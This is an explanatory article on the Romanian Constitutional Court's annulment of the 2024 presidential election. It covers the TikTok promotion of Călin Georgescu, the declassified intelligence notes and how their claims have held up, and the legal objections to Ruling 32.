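# Romania's Constitutional Court annulment of the 2024 presidential election

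## The election and the twelve days before the ruling

On 6 December 2024 the Constitutional Court of Romania annulled the presidential election. Romanians had voted in the first round on 24 November, and the two leading candidates were to meet in a run-off on 8 December. Some citizens abroad had already cast their run-off ballots. Four days before the annulment, the Court had declared the first round valid. Between the two rulings, President Klaus Iohannis published notes in which the intelligence services described a covert online campaign for the first-round winner, the far-right independent Călin Georgescu, and suggested that a state was behind it.

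Public argument about the annulment tends to treat three questions as one: whether anyone broke Romanian electoral law, whether Russia was responsible, and whether the Court was entitled to annul the election. Answering one does not settle the others, because a campaign can hide its spending without Russian help, and a court may lack the power to annul an election even if a campaign broke the law.

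### The presidency and the institutions around it

Romanians elect their president directly, for five years. To win in the first round, a candidate needs the votes of more than half of all registered voters, not just of those who vote. If nobody reaches that threshold, the top two candidates meet in a runoff two weeks later, and the one with more votes wins. ODIHR, the election-observing office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes these rules in *Romania Repeat Presidential Election 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025). A first-round win is close to impossible. Turnout in November 2024 was 52.55%, so a candidate would have needed about 95% of the ballots. In practice, the first round picks two finalists, and the gap between second and third place matters most.

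The president shares executive power with a prime minister who depends on parliament. The president nominates the prime minister, commands the armed forces and represents Romania abroad, but has little control over legislation. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the president cannot propose ordinary laws, may send a law back to parliament only once, and may dissolve parliament only in narrow circumstances. In Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn’t* (2024), the constitutional lawyer Bianca Selejan-Gutan wrote that the 2024 election mattered less for these powers than for what a pro-European president would stand for in a country with a war on its border.

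The president also chairs the Supreme Council of National Defence (CSAT in Romanian), whose members include ministers and the heads of the intelligence services. CSAT has no role in running elections.

The Constitutional Court has nine judges, who each serve a single nine-year term. The president, the Senate and the Chamber of Deputies each choose three. The Court mainly checks laws against the constitution, but under Article 146(f) it also oversees the procedure for electing the president and confirms the result. Its decisions cannot be appealed. It had already intervened once in this election, in October 2024, when it struck out the candidacy of Diana Șoșoacă, leader of the nationalist party S.O.S. Romania, because of her statements and conduct. Some Romanian lawyers and politicians thought even then that the Court had exceeded its powers.

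Two other bodies administer elections. The Central Electoral Bureau, which exists only for the duration of each election, registers the candidates and runs the vote. The Permanent Electoral Authority handles logistics and campaign finance.

### The first round

The Permanent Electoral Authority finished adding up the records of all 20,059 polling stations on 25 November. Rotaru (2024), in *PresidentialElection2024/AEP announces vote count completed*, gives its figures for all fourteen names on the ballot, of which these are the first seven:

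| Candidate | Party | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Călin Georgescu | Independent | 2,120,404 | 22.94% |
| Elena Lasconi | Save Romania Union (USR) | 1,772,503 | 19.18% |
| Marcel Ciolacu | Social Democratic Party (PSD) | 1,769,761 | 19.15% |
| George Simion | Alliance for the Union of Romanians (AUR) | 1,281,327 | 13.86% |
| Nicolae Ciucă | National Liberal Party (PNL) | 811,952 | 8.79% |
| Mircea Geoană | Independent | 583,900 | 6.32% |
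| Hunor Kelemen | Democratic Alliance of Hungarians (UDMR) | 416,353 | 4.50% |

The final tally differed from this count by a few votes and put Lasconi 2,740 votes ahead of Ciolacu, according to Marica's *Romania presidential elections 2024*. More than 9.46 million people voted.

Almost nobody had expected Georgescu to lead. OSW's *Romania*, an analysis from a Warsaw research institute, gives his polling average as about 5%. A poll AtlasIntel conducted from 20 to 22 November captured some of his late rise but still had him at 8.1%, behind Ciolacu, Lasconi, Simion and Ciucă. Exit polls on election night again showed Ciolacu first, but by the next morning Georgescu was ahead. He had not taken part in any televised debate and the mainstream media had hardly covered him, though his TikTok videos had drawn millions of views in the last days of the campaign.

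Neither governing party's candidate reached the run-off. Ciolacu, the sitting prime minister, was the first Social Democratic candidate to miss it. He resigned as party leader but stayed on as head of government. Ciucă, whose result was the National Liberals' worst since the fall of communism, also resigned as party leader. The run-off would be between Lasconi, a small-town mayor and former journalist who led a liberal, pro-European party, and Georgescu, who had praised Romanian fascist leaders and Vladimir Putin. Within days, crowds in Bucharest protested against Georgescu.

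### The CSAT statement and the recount

Two separate inquiries into the vote came to a head on Thursday 28 November. They dealt with different candidates and different alleged wrongs.

Iohannis had convened CSAT that day to hear what the security services knew. Kelt (2024), in *The Supreme Council for the Defense of the Country*, reproduces most of the statement that followed. The council said it had found cyber-attacks aimed at influencing the fairness of the election, and that Romania, like other states on NATO's eastern flank, had become a priority target for hostile actors, "especially Russia". It also accused TikTok of favoring a presidential candidate whom it did not name, but whom Romanian newsrooms understood to be Georgescu. The council said TikTok had not marked him as a political candidate or made him label his videos with the identification code that electoral law requires. As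 a result, it said, the platform's algorithms held back posts by his rivals, whom TikTok did treat as candidates, while his own spread freely. The council added that TikTok had ignored a Central Electoral Bureau decision on the matter.

The statement discussed Russia and the unnamed candidate in separate paragraphs. CSAT alleged that the candidate had broken the rules on labelling, but it put most of the blame on TikTok. It did not say that Russia had organised his campaign. It published none of the documents behind its conclusions, and asked prosecutors, the security services and the election authorities to look into them urgently. TikTok answered the same day that it had found no sign of a covert influence operation or of foreign influence on its platform, according to Romania Insider's *TikTok rejects Romania's allegation of preferential treatment given to far-right presidential candidate*.

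The Constitutional Court was meeting to confirm the first-round result, but first had to deal with two requests for annulment. It rejected one, from the minor candidate Sebastian Popescu, because he had filed it too late. The other, from Cristian Terheș, a member of the European Parliament who had won about 1% of the vote, was aimed at Lasconi. G4Media's *Romania’s Constitutional Court calls for recount in presidential election* describes his main argument, which concerned votes for Ludovic Orban, a candidate who had withdrawn but was still on the ballot. Officials at several polling stations had corrected Orban's count sharply downwards, reportedly from 58 to 1 in one case and from 35 to 1 in another, and Terheș alleged that valid votes for Orban had gone to Lasconi. He also complained that her party had urged people to vote while polling stations abroad were still open, when campaigning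 is illegal.

Neither complaint concerned Georgescu. The first complaint mattered, though, because only 2,740 votes separated second place from third. One misplaced vote in every seven polling stations would have been enough to decide whether Lasconi or Ciolacu reached the run-off. Under Article 52 of the presidential election law, the Court may annul an election for fraud only if the fraud changed who won or which candidates went through. The judges unanimously ordered the Central Electoral Bureau to recount every ballot, including spoiled ones, and set a hearing for the following afternoon. An official told G4Media that counting 9.4 million ballots by then was almost impossible. On 29 November the Court postponed its decision until Monday 2 December.

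Romania held a parliamentary election on 1 December. Pro-Western parties together won the most votes, but far-right parties took about 30% of the seats.

### Ruling 31

In Ruling 31 of 2 December, the Court unanimously rejected Terheș's complaint as unfounded, confirmed the first-round result and called the run-off for 8 December.

The recount was incomplete. Marinescu (2024), in *CCR*, reports that the Bureau had recounted the ballots cast inside Romania but those from only 161 of the 950 polling stations abroad, leaving some 643,000 votes still to recount. The gap is awkward because Lasconi owed her second place to voters abroad. Inside the country, the recount had Ciolacu well ahead of her, by 1,750,031 votes to 1,623,482. The Court's president, Marian Enache, explained that nobody had contested the votes from abroad, and that the judges saw the differences found in the domestic recount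 as possible clerical errors, not fraud. The omission probably did no harm, since Lasconi had gained about 4,000 votes from the domestic recount, more than her whole margin over Ciolacu, and Marinescu concluded that a full recount would have left her in second place.

In Ruling 31, the judges settled whether officials had counted the ballots honestly. They did not examine how Georgescu had campaigned or who had paid for his campaign. Selejan-Gutan writes in the Verfassungsblog article that they could have asked CSAT for its classified material, since the council had made its concerns public four days earlier, but chose to rely on the recount alone.

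For two days the run-off looked certain to go ahead. The National Liberals and the Hungarian party backed Lasconi, three nationalist parties backed Georgescu, and the Social Democrats declined to back either. A Sociopol survey of 3 and 4 December put Georgescu ahead by 63% to 37%, while AtlasIntel, polling between 28 November and 5 December, put Lasconi narrowly ahead.

### The notes and Ruling 32

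On 4 December Iohannis declassified the information notes that CSAT had discussed on 28 November. They came from the domestic intelligence service (SRI), the foreign intelligence service (SIE), the agency that runs the state's secure networks (STS) and the interior ministry's internal protection directorate. The services alleged coordinated manipulation of social media and undeclared money behind Georgescu's campaign, and pointed to the involvement of a "state actor", meaning a government or a body working for one. The Prosecutor General's office opened an investigation.

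New requests to annul the first round reached the Court on 5 December. That evening the Court announced that the deadline for challenging the first round had passed and it would not look at the complaints until after the run-off.

The next day the court annulled the election. The judges acted on their own initiative, not on any of the late complaints. The Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), the text of Ruling 32, shows that they opened the file and decided it on the same day. All nine agreed. Relying on the intelligence services' notes, they held that breaches of electoral law had tainted the whole process, and they cancelled all of it, including the government decisions that had set the date and timetable. Candidates would have to register again and collect at least 200,000 new signatures each.

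By then the run-off had begun abroad, where polling stations had opened on 6 December. About 37,000 votes had already been cast there, according to OSW, and the judges expressly cancelled those too. The Central Electoral Bureau stopped the voting the same day and closed the electoral offices the next day.

Both finalists condemned the ruling. Georgescu called it "practically an officialised coup d'état" in a speech that Cristescu quotes at length in *Doi ani de la anularea alegerilor* (2026). Lasconi, who stood to lose her chance at the presidency in the run-off, said that the Romanian state had trampled on democracy and that the vote should have gone ahead. Ciolacu, whom voters had eliminated and whose party now had a second chance, called the annulment "the only correct solution" in a statement that Marica quotes in *Romanian Constitutional Court annuls presidential election, orders complete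 restart*. He also said that Russian interference had blatantly distorted the result, but the judges did not mention Russia in Ruling 32.

Iohannis, whose term was to end on 21 December, stayed in office on the Court's authority until he resigned in February 2025. The president of the Senate, Ilie Bolojan, then became interim president. Romania reran the election on 4 and 18 May 2025, after the authorities had kept Georgescu off the ballot. According to the official figures in Pană's *Presidential elections* (2025), Simion won the first round with 40.96% to 20.99% for Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest. Dan won the run-off with 53.6%.

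## What the declassified intelligence notes said and how the evidence has held up

Iohannis released five documents, two from the SRI and one from each of the other three services. The documents are short and mostly state what the services believed without explaining how they knew it. The interior ministry's note is heavily redacted in a passage about individual supporters of Georgescu, and the SIE text is only an excerpt from a longer note.

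### The TikTok accounts

The Romanian Intelligence Service (SRI)'s *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* is the most detailed of the five. The SRI described an "aggressive promotional campaign" that got around electoral law and exploited social media algorithms. It traced Georgescu's rise from under 1% in polls at the start of November to 10.6% on 20 and 21 November, and attributed that rise above all to TikTok.

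The SRI's central claim was that a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts, directly associated with the campaign, became very active two weeks before the vote. It said 797 of these accounts dated from 2016 and had done almost nothing until 11 November. Each account had its own IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, whereas fake accounts in a bot farm often share them. The SRI saw this as a way to hide the network's size. (The unofficial English translation has "facilitate" where the sense requires "hinder".) But accounts belonging to separate people would also be expected to have separate addresses.

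The SRI found the coordination on Telegram, a messaging app. A channel called Propagator, set up in June 2024, gave its subscribers hashtags, strings of emoji and ready-made videos to post, and taught them to re-record clips so that TikTok would treat them as original. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 on 1 December. CSAT met on 28 November, so the SRI must have updated the note after the meeting, and the published text is not quite the one the council discussed.

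The SRI did not explain how it reached 25,000, and the figures it obtained from TikTok are much smaller. TikTok told the Romanian authorities about 1,183 accounts that put the tag #CG11 on all their videos. Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and the SRI wrote that the rest belonged to real people who posted voluntarily. Another 83 accounts left 2,912 comments with the same strings of emoji, and nearly a quarter of those comments came from Georgescu's official account.

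On 7 December TikTok told the European Commission that it had neither found nor received any evidence of a 25,000-account network, so that figure depends on the SRI's assertion. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, published TikTok's reply from documents the committee had subpoenaed.

Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), a long and strongly partisan critique of the notes, calls the claim that the 797 accounts date from 2016 laughable because TikTok did not exist under that name then. The objection is weaker than it sounds, since accounts from an older app, Musical.ly, moved to TikTok in 2018. Still, an old account that suddenly becomes active is weak evidence of a plot, because marketers often reuse old accounts.

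The claim that somebody coordinated the promotion has better support, some of it from outside the state. On 23 November, the day before the vote, the Romanian think tank Expert Forum described two strategies, one using a coordinated network that promoted Georgescu openly and the other using influencers who promoted him indirectly without marking their posts as paid. ApTI, a digital-rights association, quoted Expert Forum's brief in an open letter about TikTok's role.

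### Influencers, Peșchir and the National Liberals

The interior ministry's directorate focused on influencers in its note, which the state news agency Agerpres summarised in *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania*. The note said that more than 100 influencers, with over 8 million active followers between them, had taken part in the campaign since the start of November and were paid about 400 lei (€80) per 20,000 followers. They followed a script about the qualities a president should have and used neutral hashtags such as #echilibrușiverticalitate, "balance and integrity". Most did not know they were promoting a particular candidate. His name appeared in the comments under their videos, where the directorate saw signs that someone had created fake accounts to post it.

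The directorate also reported that it had seen no artificial amplification on TikTok before 24 November. Views reached the often-cited hundreds of millions only after 25 November, when the first round was over, so the total cannot explain how Georgescu won it.

According to Brussels Signal, the tax authority found on 20 December that the National Liberal Party, whose own candidate was Nicolae Ciucă, had paid for the "balance and integrity" campaign. The BBC gave the same account in April 2025, in a passage quoted by the House Judiciary Committee. A party in the governing coalition had thus paid for part of what the interior ministry had presented as a suspicious operation for Georgescu.

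Accounts differ on what the National Liberals intended. Brussels Signal writes that they wanted to raise Georgescu's profile to help their own candidate, Ciucă. The Romanian news site Spotmedia argues in its *Analysis of declassified reports* that the party paid to promote Ciucă and that Russia hijacked the campaign by filling the comments with Georgescu's name. The interior ministry's description of the comments fits a hijacking, but the hijackers could just as easily have been Georgescu's own supporters. Spotmedia also writes of hundreds of millions of bot comments, but the ministry gave figures of that size for views.

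The House Judiciary Committee overstates the case when it writes that another Romanian party funded the alleged Russian campaign. The National Liberals' money explains the neutral influencer videos, but not the Telegram channel or the payments that the SRI traced to Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian who had worked as a programmer for cryptocurrency firms.

Georgescu declared a campaign budget of zero lei. Peșchir, using the TikTok account "bogpr", gave $381,000 to users who promoted Georgescu between 24 October and 24 November, some of it after campaigning had legally ended. The SRI wrote that TikTok had confirmed both Peșchir's identity and the sum. *Declassified Romanian intelligence suggests 'state actor' behind Georgescu's campaign* (Rogal and Gurban, 2024) also reports that TikTok admitted receiving €362,500 from Peșchir, about the same amount.

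The SRI wrote that Peșchir had donated more than €1 million on TikTok through the account, but it did not say over what period or how much went to people promoting Georgescu. Press reports often give this figure as the cost of the campaign, which the SRI's wording does not support. Only the $381,000 has a stated link to the election. The SRI added that a South African company had offered influencers €1,000 to share a video, and that Peșchir lived beyond his company's apparent means. It did not allege that his money came from Russia or any other state.

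Prosecutors had Peșchir arrested in March 2025 on suspicion of bribing voters, an allegation that bears directly on the payments. In September 2025 they indicted Georgescu, mainly over an alleged plot against the constitutional order after the annulment, so that case helps little in judging what the services wrote about his campaign. Neither the arrest nor the indictment is a finding of guilt.

### The attacks on election computers

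The Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 2 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* begins with cyberattacks on election systems. The service had counted more than 85,000 attempts to break in, launched from computers in over 33 countries. Many used common methods, such as feeding malicious code to a database through a web form.

In at least one successful attack, on 19 November, intruders compromised a map server at the Permanent Electoral Authority that was connected to both the internet and the authority's internal network. Passwords for election websites later appeared on cybercrime platforms of Russian origin, but this does not establish who stole them. The SRI wrote that it had no clear data on the attacker or the effect on the election, but inferred from the scale and methods that the attacker had the resources of a state-sponsored group.

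The STS, the agency that runs the counting systems, gave a much less alarming account. In a press release of 28 November, it said it had no sign of any attack that had altered election data (STS, 2024). The electronic results matched the official results, which are the signed paper records from the polling stations. According to Agerpres's summary, the agency's declassified note likewise reported no compromised voting data and said the STS had blocked the attacks on its own systems.

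The SRI and the STS were mostly describing different machines, although Spotmedia's *Conflict between SRI and STS regarding the cybersecurity of elections* presents this as a clash between the services. The breached map server belonged to the Permanent Electoral Authority, while the STS ran the systems that recorded turnout and added up results. However, the SRI did name a training server supplied by the STS as one possible source of the stolen passwords. Neither service reported that an attack had changed any votes, and the recount of paper ballots inside Romania provided a check that did not depend on computers.

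### The "state actor" and Russia

The best-known claim in the notes, from the second half of the same SRI document, is that the activity of the TikTok accounts "was allegedly coordinated by a state actor", who "would have used" another channel to spread messages on the platform. Romanian writers often use the conditional to report something they do not vouch for.

The passage reads most naturally as the SRI relaying TikTok's analysis, so the claim may not have been the SRI's own. The service introduced it with information "obtained from TikTok representatives" about an analysis of the campaign, then listed that analysis's conclusions. It did not say who had drawn each conclusion, but it ended by explaining what "TikTok believes".

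If so, the company had already contradicted it in public. In a letter dated 27 November, the day before CSAT met, TikTok (2024) reported no sign of covert or foreign influence. Perhaps somebody at TikTok voiced a suspicion that the company did not share, or perhaps the SRI mixed its own view into the list, but the published documents do not settle the question.

Apart from the bare mention of a state actor, everything on the list would fit a well-run domestic campaign as well as a state-run one. The analysts had found no direct link between the accounts, which posted from many different places, and no bot farms on the platform. They thought that a very good digital marketing company was behind the campaign and that the people posting were in effect coordinated volunteers. Brussels Signal treats the marketing company and the state actor as mutually exclusive, but a government can hire a marketing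 company.

The SRI did not say which state it meant. A separate document, the Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024), discusses Russia. In it, the SIE wrote that Moscow regarded Romania as an enemy state and a priority target, and that supporting Eurosceptic candidates was one of its methods. The excerpt does not mention Georgescu or the accounts that promoted him. Instead, its examples from Romania include false stories about Ukrainian refugees burning warehouses, which spread on X, Telegram and Facebook. It mentions TikTok only in connection with elections in Moldova.

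The SIE described Russia's general practice, while the SRI reported an unnamed state's alleged role in this campaign. Many readers combined the two claims. Spotmedia points out that the SIE excerpt begins with the word "Russia" and takes this as an indirect answer to which state was involved. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, wrote that Romanian intelligence had found Russian campaigns to interfere in Romanian elections. The Romanian Foreign Ministry was also firmer than the intelligence services, saying on 5 December that the notes showed "unprecedented and significant foreign interference" (Agerpres, 2024).

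The interior ministry came closest to identifying a specific link to Russia. Its analysts found that the influencers' posts reused part of an opening text that other influencers had used to promote a pro-Russian candidate in Moldova. According to Brussels Signal, they also compared the campaign with "Brother Next to Brother", which Russians had run in Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. That comparison is weak because it rests on the use of small influencers and Telegram, which anyone can use. The shared text is stronger evidence because it suggests a common author or deliberate copying. But the tax authority later traced the main hashtag of those same influencer posts to the National Liberals, which makes the shared text much harder to read as a sign of Russian direction.

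Later evidence has shown Russian activity around the election but has not connected it to Georgescu's campaign. In November 2024, TikTok removed 11 accounts targeting audiences in Romania and Moldova that it associated with Sputnik, a Russian state media outlet (TikTok, 2024). *ANCOM confirmă, Federația Rusă se implică în alegerile din România* (Luca, 2025) reports that two days before the rerun in May 2025, the Romanian communications regulator tied Russia to a network of cloned websites that imitated government bodies and news organisations. Both findings support the SIE's general picture, although the regulator's finding concerned the rerun, not the annulled vote.

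### TikTok's account and the Commission's case

TikTok said on 27 November that it had found no covert operation, but by 6 December it was reporting that it had disrupted a network run from Romania in late November. According to the House Judiciary Committee, TikTok told the Commission that it had found three covert networks during the election period, none of them based in Russia. Only one promoted Georgescu, and it operated from Romania and had fewer than 2,000 followers.

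These submissions are the best public evidence against the SRI's account of a vast hidden network, but TikTok was not a neutral source. The Commission was already questioning it about its conduct, and the EU's Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a platform's global revenue, so TikTok had reason to report that it had missed nothing large. It can also see only what happens on its own platform, and the SRI said the organisers worked mainly on Telegram.

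The committee's staff were themselves arguing that the Commission uses the Act to censor conservatives. They describe the 25,000 accounts as the key allegation of Russian interference, although the SRI never wrote that the accounts were Russian. Nuttall (2026) reports in *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference* that the Commission called the report's allegations "pure nonsense". Veridica's *FAKE NEWS*, a Romanian fact-check, says that the report casts doubt on Russian involvement but reaches no conclusion about it.

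The same documents also support part of what the Romanian services alleged. On 28 November TikTok told Romania's media regulator that it had seen suspicious activity around videos for Georgescu that might be undisclosed paid promotion. This fits the complaint about labelling, which is the best documented of the allegations. On 20 November the Central Electoral Bureau ordered the removal of Georgescu's campaign material that lacked the identification code, a decision CSAT accused TikTok of ignoring. TikTok asked for the code, and the Permanent Electoral Authority could not find it in any of his posts. TikTok reported on 22 November that it had blocked the posts inside Romania, but the Romanian Intelligence Service wrote that campaign content was still visible there on election day.

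Romanian officials also overreached. TikTok's correspondence, cited by the House Judiciary Committee, shows that after the first round officials told the company to remove all material containing images of Georgescu. TikTok refused to take down posts by private citizens.

On 5 December the European Commission ordered TikTok to preserve its data, VSquare reports, and on 17 December it opened a formal investigation into whether TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks it posed to elections (Fortune, 2024). The case concerns the platform's duties, so even a finding against TikTok would not identify who organised the campaign. After the May 2025 rerun, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, wrote to two members of the European Parliament that her staff were still collecting facts, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference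 in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections*.

### How much the secrecy explains

Brussels Signal is right that the services published no evidence that a state actor was involved and that redactions make the notes hard to judge. But it wrongly says the SRI alleged only "evasion" of the rules and not a breach, a distinction that matters for electoral law. The SRI explicitly wrote that Peșchir's payments broke Romanian electoral law. Brussels Signal also guesses that the SIE's full note stayed secret because it cleared Georgescu.

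Defenders of the notes reply that intelligence services seldom publish their proof. Spotmedia writes that such reports are based on recordings and documents closed to the public, and it quotes Iohannis as saying on 18 December that Romania had established that there was foreign influence, with significant help from its strategic partners. These claims may be true, but nobody outside the services can check them. Secrecy also doesn't explain every gap in the evidence, because the SRI admitted in a note to the country's highest security council that it had no clear data on who had attacked the election computers.

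Defenders of the annulment have a stronger case on money and labelling, where TikTok and the electoral authorities confirmed much of what the intelligence services had alleged. None of that evidence identifies a foreign sponsor.

| Claim | Source in the notes | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| Georgescu's campaign material lacked the compulsory code | Both SRI notes, interior ministry | Confirmed by the electoral authorities |
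| Influencers were paid for unlabelled promotion | SRI note 1, interior ministry | Confirmed, but the National Liberals paid for part of it |
| Peșchir paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu | SRI note 1 | Confirmed by TikTok |
| The campaign had a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts | SRI note 1 | Disputed; TikTok found no evidence of it |
| Hackers attacked election systems | SRI note 2, STS | Confirmed, with one server breached; no sign of altered votes |
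| A state actor coordinated the TikTok accounts | SRI note 2, in conditional wording | Unproven |
| Russia organised the campaign for Georgescu | Not stated in the published SRI or SIE texts | Unproven |

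## How the Court justified the annulment, and the legal objections

Ruling 32 runs to ten pages and 23 numbered paragraphs. The judges referred to Georgescu as "one of the candidates" without naming him, and they did not name Russia or any other state. They annulled the election because of how one candidate had campaigned and what he had declared about his spending, so the legal case does not depend on who, if anyone, backed him.

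### The reasoning of Ruling 32

The Constitutional Court of Romania first addressed its power to oversee presidential elections under Article 146(f). In paragraphs 3 to 5 of its ruling, it held that this clause must not be read narrowly, because Article 142 makes the Court the guarantor of the constitution's supremacy. On that basis, it examined the notes without a complaint and concluded that breaches of electoral law had tainted the election at every stage.

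*Preliminary Observations on the Romanian Constitutional Court's Annulment of the First Round* (Ragone, 2026), a peer-reviewed article by the Italian constitutional lawyer Sabrina Ragone, traces the Court's broad reading of its powers to a 2019 ruling. In that ruling, the Court claimed the power to check all electoral operations in a presidential election, including an implicit power for cases where the people affected have no other remedy. Until December 2024, however, lawyers had assumed that somebody had to bring a case before the Court could act.

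In paragraph 10 the judges wrote that the state has a duty to prevent unjustified interference in elections and to deal with organised disinformation. They cited a declaration on digital technologies and artificial intelligence adopted on the day of the ruling, 6 December 2024, by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional and electoral law. In paragraph 13 they added that no "state or non-state entities" may interfere through propaganda or disinformation campaigns. This was their closest reference to foreign interference, and they stated it as a general principle, not as a finding about this election.

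The judges applied these principles in paragraph 14. They held that voters had not chosen freely because one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that got around electoral law and abused social media algorithms. They found that his material lacked the labels the law requires and that the platforms had given him preferential treatment. Much of the wording closely follows the SRI's first note. The judges also wrote of "manipulation" of the vote. *Annulment of the electoral process* (Dobrescu, 2025), an English summary, calls this "vote rigging", which is misleading because the judges meant that the campaign had misled voters, not that anyone had falsified ballots.

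The finding on artificial intelligence is the hardest to trace. In paragraph 11 the judges attributed the non-transparent use of AI to the notes as a whole, without citing a particular intelligence service or passage, and in paragraph 16 they said such use must be transparent. They did not identify any AI-generated video or automated account. The main allegations in the notes concern coordinated volunteers, paid influencers, old accounts and break-ins, none of which requires AI. The nearest match is the SRI's claim that the campaign exploited TikTok's recommendation algorithms, which are a form of machine learning. The judges may have borrowed the phrase from the Venice Commission's declaration.

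In paragraph 16, on equal chances, the judges reasoned that one candidate's heavy exposure had reduced the others' online exposure in direct proportion, which harmed their right to be elected. They gave no figures. Every successful campaign takes attention from its rivals, so the argument works only if the extra exposure came from unlawful conduct. The judges also described Georgescu as the candidate who had "manipulated" digital technologies, although the notes mostly describe what supporters, influencers and TikTok did.

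The judges were more concrete about money, in paragraph 18. Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of 0 lei, which they found impossible to reconcile with the notes from the SRI and the interior ministry, or with the visible size of his campaign. TikTok confirmed that Bogdan Peșchir gave $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu, which supports the judges' conclusion. But the judges did not ask whether Georgescu knew about the payments or had to declare money that a supporter had spent. Part of the influencer campaign described in the interior ministry's note also turned out to belong to the National Liberals.

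In paragraphs 19 and 20, the Court ordered a full restart of the election, including a new campaign. If an unlawful campaign had distorted voters' choices, repeating only the vote would not have corrected the distortion.

Iohannis's term was about to end, so restarting the election raised the question of who would serve as president in the meantime. The constitution allows parliament to extend a presidential term by law in case of war or catastrophe, but neither applied. In paragraph 22, the judges instead relied on Article 83(2), which keeps a president in office until the successor takes the oath. Selejan-Gutan points out in Verfassungsblog that this clause was meant for elections held on time. She still prefers keeping Iohannis in office to having an interim president, because the constitution does not list a failed election among the events that leave the office vacant.

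### Whether the Court could bypass Article 52

Article 52 of the presidential election law already set out when the Court may annul an election. The English translation, *Law no. 370 on the election of the President of Romania Republished*, requires fraud "liable to modify the allotment of the mandate" or the order of the candidates who can enter the run-off. Parties and candidates may apply, with evidence, "within maximum 3 days after the voting is closed". If the Court annuls the round, voters repeat it on the second Sunday afterwards.

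In Ruling 32, the judges did not accept an application, meet the deadline or apply the fraud test set out in Article 52, and they ordered a different remedy from the one it provides. They did not mention the article or explain why it did not apply.

President Nicușor Dan's office defended the annulment in a November 2026 statement, quoted in Crangasu (2026), *Administrația Prezidențială reacționează la raportul AUR privind anularea alegerilor*. It argued that Article 2 of the constitution makes fair elections a condition of national sovereignty, and that Article 146(f) would be meaningless if the Court could not check whether an election was fair. On this view, Article 52 regulates only complaints from competitors, and an ordinary law cannot limit a constitutional power.

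The argument about rank is sound but incomplete, because Article 146(f) refers to supervising the procedure and confirming the result but does not mention annulment. If the Court can annul an election without regard to Article 52, the strict conditions parliament set there apply only when a candidate complains, not when the judges act on their own initiative.

The timing gives the Court a better defence. The deadline for complaints had passed about a week before Iohannis published the notes, so no candidate could have used them in a valid complaint. This is close to the situation the Court described in 2019, in which the people affected have no other remedy. The timing explains why the judges acted without a complaint, but not why they dropped the requirement that fraud could have changed the outcome.

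The same nine judges returned to that requirement five months later. In Curtea Constituțională's *Hotărârea nr.38 din 9 mai 2025* (2025), they ruled on a complaint about the rerun from the minor candidate Sebastian Popescu, who claimed, among other things, that coordinated TikTok comments had misled voters. The judges defined fraud as any illegal act before, during or after voting that distorts the voters' will and gives a competitor extra votes, and added that only fraud capable of changing the result justifies annulment. They rejected the TikTok claim because Popescu had brought no evidence, and contrasted his claim with Ruling 32. But their definition covers illegal campaigning, so they could have tested Georgescu's campaign under Article 52 in December 2024. They would then have had to address its effect on the result.

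### A reversal without a hearing

Ragone reports the Venice Commission's view that no international standard requires or forbids a constitutional court to act on its own initiative in such cases. Doing so is unusual, though, because courts normally wait for someone to bring a dispute. The Romanian judges opened and decided the case on the same day, and the ruling records no submissions from Georgescu, Lasconi or the election authorities.

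The lack of a hearing was in line with the Court's usual procedure for annulment requests. In the Popescu case, the Court explained that it decides such requests on the documents and without notifying the parties, but with a prosecutor taking part. A prosecutor argued against Popescu's complaint. The text of Ruling 32 mentions no prosecutor, and there was no complaint either, so nobody had the task of testing the case for annulment or arguing against it.

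The legal scholar Bogdan Iancu, whose work Ragone cites, called the ruling a "faux-militant democracy exercise" because of the missing guarantees. Militant democracy is the idea that a democracy may restrict people who would use its freedoms to destroy it. States that accept the idea usually require procedural safeguards, because a government could otherwise use such restrictions against ordinary opponents.

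The judges also reversed themselves. They had confirmed the first round in Ruling 31, and four days later they annulled it without mentioning that ruling. In their defence, Ruling 31 dealt with the counting of ballots, and the notes, which were new to them on 4 December, raised a different problem. But the judges already knew from CSAT's public statement of 28 November that there was something to ask about, even if they did not yet have the notes.

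### Evidence the judges had not checked

The judges treated the intelligence services' reports as established fact. They called no witnesses and asked neither TikTok nor the Permanent Electoral Authority for records. The presidency conceded in November 2026 that the evidence "was incomplete at the time of the ruling" (Rachieru, 2026, *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*). It said the Court had lacked time to check the evidence thoroughly and that later checks had confirmed the indications the Court relied on.

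The judges were under time pressure, since voting abroad had begun and the run-off was two days away. They could still have kept to the Court's announcement of the day before and examined the notes after the run-off, but annulling the election once a winner had emerged would have been even harder to defend. The judges did not discuss waiting or postponing the run-off.

Later checks have confirmed only part of the notes. That partial confirmation does not answer the objection to the Court's reliance on untested evidence, because the objection is about what the judges could know when they ruled.

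### Whether the breaches changed the result

On the official count, Georgescu finished 347,901 votes ahead of Lasconi and 350,643 ahead of Ciolacu. To miss the run-off, Georgescu had to come third. How many votes he would have had to lose depends on where they went:

| Where the lost votes go | Votes Georgescu must lose | Share of his total |
|---|---|---|
| To nobody, or to candidates below third place | 350,644 | 16.5% |
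| All to Lasconi and Ciolacu, split so as to put both ahead of him | 232,849 | 11.0% |

So unlawful promotion would have had to account for somewhere between one in nine and one in six of his votes.

The judges did not discuss a much lower threshold. Article 52 concerns who enters the run-off, which Ciolacu missed by only about 2,740 votes. If the unlawful promotion took a few thousand more votes from Ciolacu than from Lasconi, it changed the line-up even if Georgescu would have come first anyway. But nobody has shown which rivals lost votes to Georgescu. If he took more from Lasconi, the same two candidates would have reached the run-off without the promotion.

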